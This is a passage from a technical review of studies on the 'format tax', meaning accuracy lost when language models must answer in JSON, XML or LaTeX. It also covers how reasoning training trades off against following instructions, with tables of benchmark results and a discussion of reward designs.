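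Format constraints didn't lower scores on every task. On classification tasks, such as picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better. With GPT-4o mini and a newer tool that enforces a schema, the GSM8K score fell by only 2.9 points, and the score on the last-letter puzzle rose by 3.0.

### The format tax in newer models

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten newer models on competition maths (MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). They asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with only two parts to fill in, the reasoning and then the answer. A correct answer counted even if the format was wrong. The last two columns show the average change from free-form accuracy, in points:

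| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Format also enforced by constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
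| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average. Of the four closed models, only the oldest, GPT-5 nano, lost accuracy when the format was merely requested. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast gained most on the logic puzzles, where filling in a template seems to have made them work through the clues more carefully.

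Qwen3 8B's writing quality score also fell, by 13.7 points out of 100, when it had to write in LaTeX. The score still fell by 10.1 points when the judge saw the text without the LaTeX commands, so the judge wasn't reacting only to the markup.

These results show that a model can avoid the tax, but not why some do. The companies behind the closed models don't publish enough for anyone to tell whether the cause is size, general training or specific practice with formats.

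### The prompt or the decoder?

Asking a model for a specific format can reduce its accuracy more than enforcing that format through constrained decoding, which restricts what the model can write. Lee and colleagues compared the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. Averaged over the open-weight models, accuracy was 61.5% in free form, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. The request therefore accounts for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. Enforcement accounts for the other 1.6 points, but it raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%.

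The split varies by model, though. Enforcement nearly doubled OLMo 3 7B's loss. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on MATH-500 with enforced XML because it often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a promise to solve the problem. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in three models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) abandoned enforced JSON because Qwen3 4B produced far fewer correct answers with it.

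Lee and colleagues point to response length to explain why merely asking for a format can lower accuracy. In 71% of their comparisons, the formatted response was shorter than the free-form one, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong least often when the length stayed the same, and over 40% of the time when it changed most. Some answers would have changed anyway because the models picked tokens partly at random, but the pattern suggests that formatted responses leave out useful reasoning.

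The most extreme format leaves no room for reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), getting models to give only the answer reduced accuracy by about 15 points on open-ended questions but barely changed it on yes/no questions.

### Longer schemas and tighter limits

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that how much formatting hurts reasoning depends on a model's spare capacity. The experiments used a much more demanding JSON schema, with fields for understanding the problem, known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer.

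Such a prompt is also long, and length alone could confuse a model. Fan therefore wrote a control prompt that asks for the same analysis in ordinary prose. If JSON scores lower than this control, the longer instructions can't be the whole reason. These are the scores on 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
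|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Sonnet lost almost nothing, while Haiku lost 36 points, 28 more than it lost with the detailed prompt alone. On the easier problems in GSM8K, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points.

Responses could have at most 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses hit that limit. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens increased Haiku's JSON score to 84.0 and reduced its loss to 4.7 points. The new score is higher than the prose control's 80.7 under the shorter limit, so it is unclear whether JSON itself lowers Haiku's score when responses have room to finish. GPT-4o mini's result is better evidence for Fan's argument, because none of its responses hit the limit and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34 to 36.

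Fan also tested the strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 AIME competition problems. Its score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it had to answer in JSON. Ten problems went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, which could be chance (p = 0.09). A four-point loss on GPQA wasn't significant either. Pooling the two tests gives p = 0.024, but Fan chose to pool them after seeing the results. This is weak evidence that JSON slightly lowers Opus's accuracy on hard problems.

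The Sonnet result is also in doubt, because the model's score with the long schema fell from 93% in the original batch to 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the test. Its scores on the other prompts held steady. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic served the model, which may be right, but nothing in the experiment confirms it.

### How the two papers fit together

Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both papers, with no loss in one and a 36-point loss in the other. The difference probably lies in the schema and the token limit. Lee and colleagues used two fields and allowed 8,192 tokens. Fan tried simpler schemas as well:

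| Model | Free text | One reasoning field | Structured steps | Long schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

With one reasoning field in the schema, Haiku did at least as well as in free text, just as Lee and colleagues found. A schema with only an answer field cut GPT-4o's score to 17.0, presumably because it left no room for reasoning.

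Researchers still disagree about what makes a model's reasoning vulnerable to formatting requirements. According to Fan, JSON hurts when a problem is close to the limit of what the model can do, and as a rule of thumb, a model that scores above 90% should be safe. But Lee and colleagues found losses in open-weight models even with short schemas. OLMo 3.1 32B lost an average of five points on MATH-500, although it solves 91.4% of those problems in free form. Fan tested no open-weight models, and Lee and colleagues tested no closed model as large as Opus, so neither paper's results settle the question for the models in the other.

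### Reason first, format afterwards

Both papers find that the loss mostly disappears if the model solves the problem before it deals with the format. Lee and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. Either the model answers in free form and a second call converts the answer to the required format, or the model uses extended thinking, writing out its reasoning in a separate section before the response. The table shows the average change on MATH-500, in points. The last column compares formatted with free-form answers when thinking is on for both.

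| Model | Reasoning inside the format | Answer first, convert in a second call | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −7 | +2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −8 | −1 | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −7 | +1 | 0 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −10 | 0 | −3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −6 | +1 | 0 |

The second call is safer than thinking. Over all tasks and formats, it significantly improved scores in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, while thinking improved them in 43 and worsened them in 11. Thinking also didn't improve the quality of writing in LaTeX, and it lowered OLMo 3 7B's free-form score on the logic puzzles from 69.3 to 51.7, probably because the model often ran out of tokens.

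The second call takes more time and tokens, but a single prompt can achieve much of the same effect. Fan told models to reason freely and then write the JSON in the same response. Haiku's score rose from 54.3 to 82.0, compared with 89.0 in free text, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 37.4 to 56.7, compared with 59.6 in free text. With extended thinking, Opus 4.7's JSON score on AIME rose from 91.0% to 94.7%.

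### Training for reasoning can lower compliance

Reasoning models often solve the problem but fail to follow the instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark of 420 maths problems with one to three constraints each, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3 14B, met every constraint on only 50.7% of the problems. Adding the constraints also lowered the accuracy of 21 of the 23 models.

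To see whether training causes the weakness, they trained several Qwen2.5 models on maths prompts that contained no constraints. Supervised fine-tuning used worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. One variant added 0.1 to the reward if the model put its reasoning between special markers.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B: compliance | Qwen2.5 7B: maths | Qwen2.5-Math 7B: compliance | Qwen2.5-Math 7B: maths |
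|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 20.7 |
| SFT | 7.9 | 23.1 | 8.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 32.8 | 8.6 | 40.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5 | 28.4 | 7.9 | 32.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with marker reward | 14.5 | 24.8 | 7.9 | 32.7 |

Maths performance improved and compliance fell in every case. But these models followed few constraints before training, so the falls are small in absolute terms. After reinforcement learning alone, Qwen2.5-Math 7B complied with eight fewer of the 420 prompts. SFT reduced compliance more than reinforcement learning did in Qwen2.5 7B, which fits the earlier evidence on forgetting.

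Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning contributes to poor compliance by putting more text between the instruction and the answer. When they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3 32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. When they trained a small reasoning model with a response limit of about 8,000 tokens instead of about 1,000, it scored lower on compliance (14.3 versus 19.1) and higher on maths (39.8 versus 28.7).

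The reward in these experiments depended on correct answers and not on the constraints, so the model could stop following the constraints without losing reward. The results therefore don't prove that the two skills are incompatible.

### Newer evidence on thinking and compliance

Switching reasoning on and off in the same model isolates its effect more cleanly. Senthil Kumar (2026) did this on IFEval in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*. Thinking lowered the scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 points. It raised the scores of three of Tencent's Hunyuan models by 1.5 to 3.3 points and left a fourth unchanged.

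These small averages combine larger effects in opposite directions. For the Qwen3 models, thinking raised scores by 5.3 points on constraints that require counting or planning the whole response, and lowered them by 8.5 points on those that depend on exact wording or punctuation. Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which weakens that evidence, but the pattern also held for all four Hunyuan models. Much of the loss seems to come from longer answers, which have more chances to break a constraint. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about two points.

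Reasoning helps on IFBench, as expected, because many of its constraints involve counting and planning. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 83.1% on IFBench after training on constraints with thinking always on, level with the best models in the rankings given earlier. The training rewarded compliance directly, which the MathIF experiments did not do.

*The Instruction Gap* (2026) also concludes that reasoning improves instruction following, based on 13 models answering business questions from documents. But it compares different models, so differences other than reasoning could explain the result.

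### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users may also want to control how a model reasons, for example to read the reasoning in their own language or to keep it short. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested six open-weight models on 300 questions with such instructions. On average, the models followed the instructions in 15.6% of their reasoning traces, and the best model did so in 25.0%. When the same instructions applied to the response instead, average compliance was 57.3%. No model reasoned in JSON or in capitals when told to.

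Training GPT-OSS-20B on corrected examples of reasoning raised its compliance from 11% to 27% but lowered its accuracy from 77% to 73%. With more training, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. Kwon and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to overfitting, since the training questions were unlike those in the test.

A recent method mostly avoids this loss. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, let Qwen3 32B reason until it broke the instruction. A script or GPT-5 then replaced the few tokens where it went wrong, and the model carried on from there. Training used only the replaced tokens as targets, fewer than two per correction on average. They compared this with GRPO and with SFT on complete responses from GPT-5:

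| Qwen3 32B | Compliance on ReasonIF | Accuracy on the same questions | Olympiad maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13 | 96 | 61 |
| GRPO, rewarded for compliance | 64 | 91 | 60 |
| SFT on GPT-5's responses | 92 | 94 | 43 |
| Small corrections, updated during training | 97 | 95 | 59 |

GRPO produced lower compliance than the corrections did, probably because a single reward for a long piece of reasoning doesn't identify which part was wrong. The corrections generalized only partly, raising compliance from 2% to 34% on three kinds of instruction absent from training.

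Yakovleva and colleagues measured accuracy with the instruction removed, so their results show that the model kept its ability to solve problems, but not whether it solves them equally well while following the instruction.

### Can training remove the format tax?

An obvious approach is to reward a model for both correctness and format. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) gives a response one point for a correct answer and one for following the format, which includes a reasoning section of at least 100 characters so that the model doesn't skip the reasoning. A wrong answer in the right format therefore scores the same as a right answer in the wrong format.

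*InftyThink+* (2026) uses no format reward. Its model reasons in rounds, and software has to read each round's output to start the next. If the format breaks, the model never reaches an answer and gets almost no reward, so rewarding correct answers already teaches the format. The paper also raises the concern that a separate format reward would favour filling in templates over reasoning well. Omitting the format reward works only if the grading program enforces the format.

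No study seems to have shown that either kind of reward removes the format tax. Showing this would require measuring accuracy in free text and in the required format, both before and after training. Suppose a model scores 84 in free text and 75 in JSON, a tax of nine points. After training, it scores 80 in JSON. If its free-text score is still 84, the tax has fallen to four points. If its free-text score has risen to 89, the model has become better at maths and the tax is unchanged. If its free-text score has fallen to 80, the tax has disappeared, but partly because the model got worse in free text. The accuracy scores that Lu and colleagues reported after training on large schemas were all for answers in JSON, so they can't show whether the gap to free text changed.

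Some closed models show little or no format tax, which suggests that training can remove it, though perhaps one format at a time. GPT-5.4 nano did well with enforced JSON but scored only 29.5% with enforced XML. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% on the same XML prompt. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on JSON.

Rewarding the format alone could even increase the accuracy lost to formatting. Training with checkers often shortens responses, and answers that are correct without the format tend to become wrong when the formatted response is shorter. No experiment has tested this directly. Until one does, developers who train for a format have good reason to also reward correct answers and let the model finish reasoning before it begins the formatted output.
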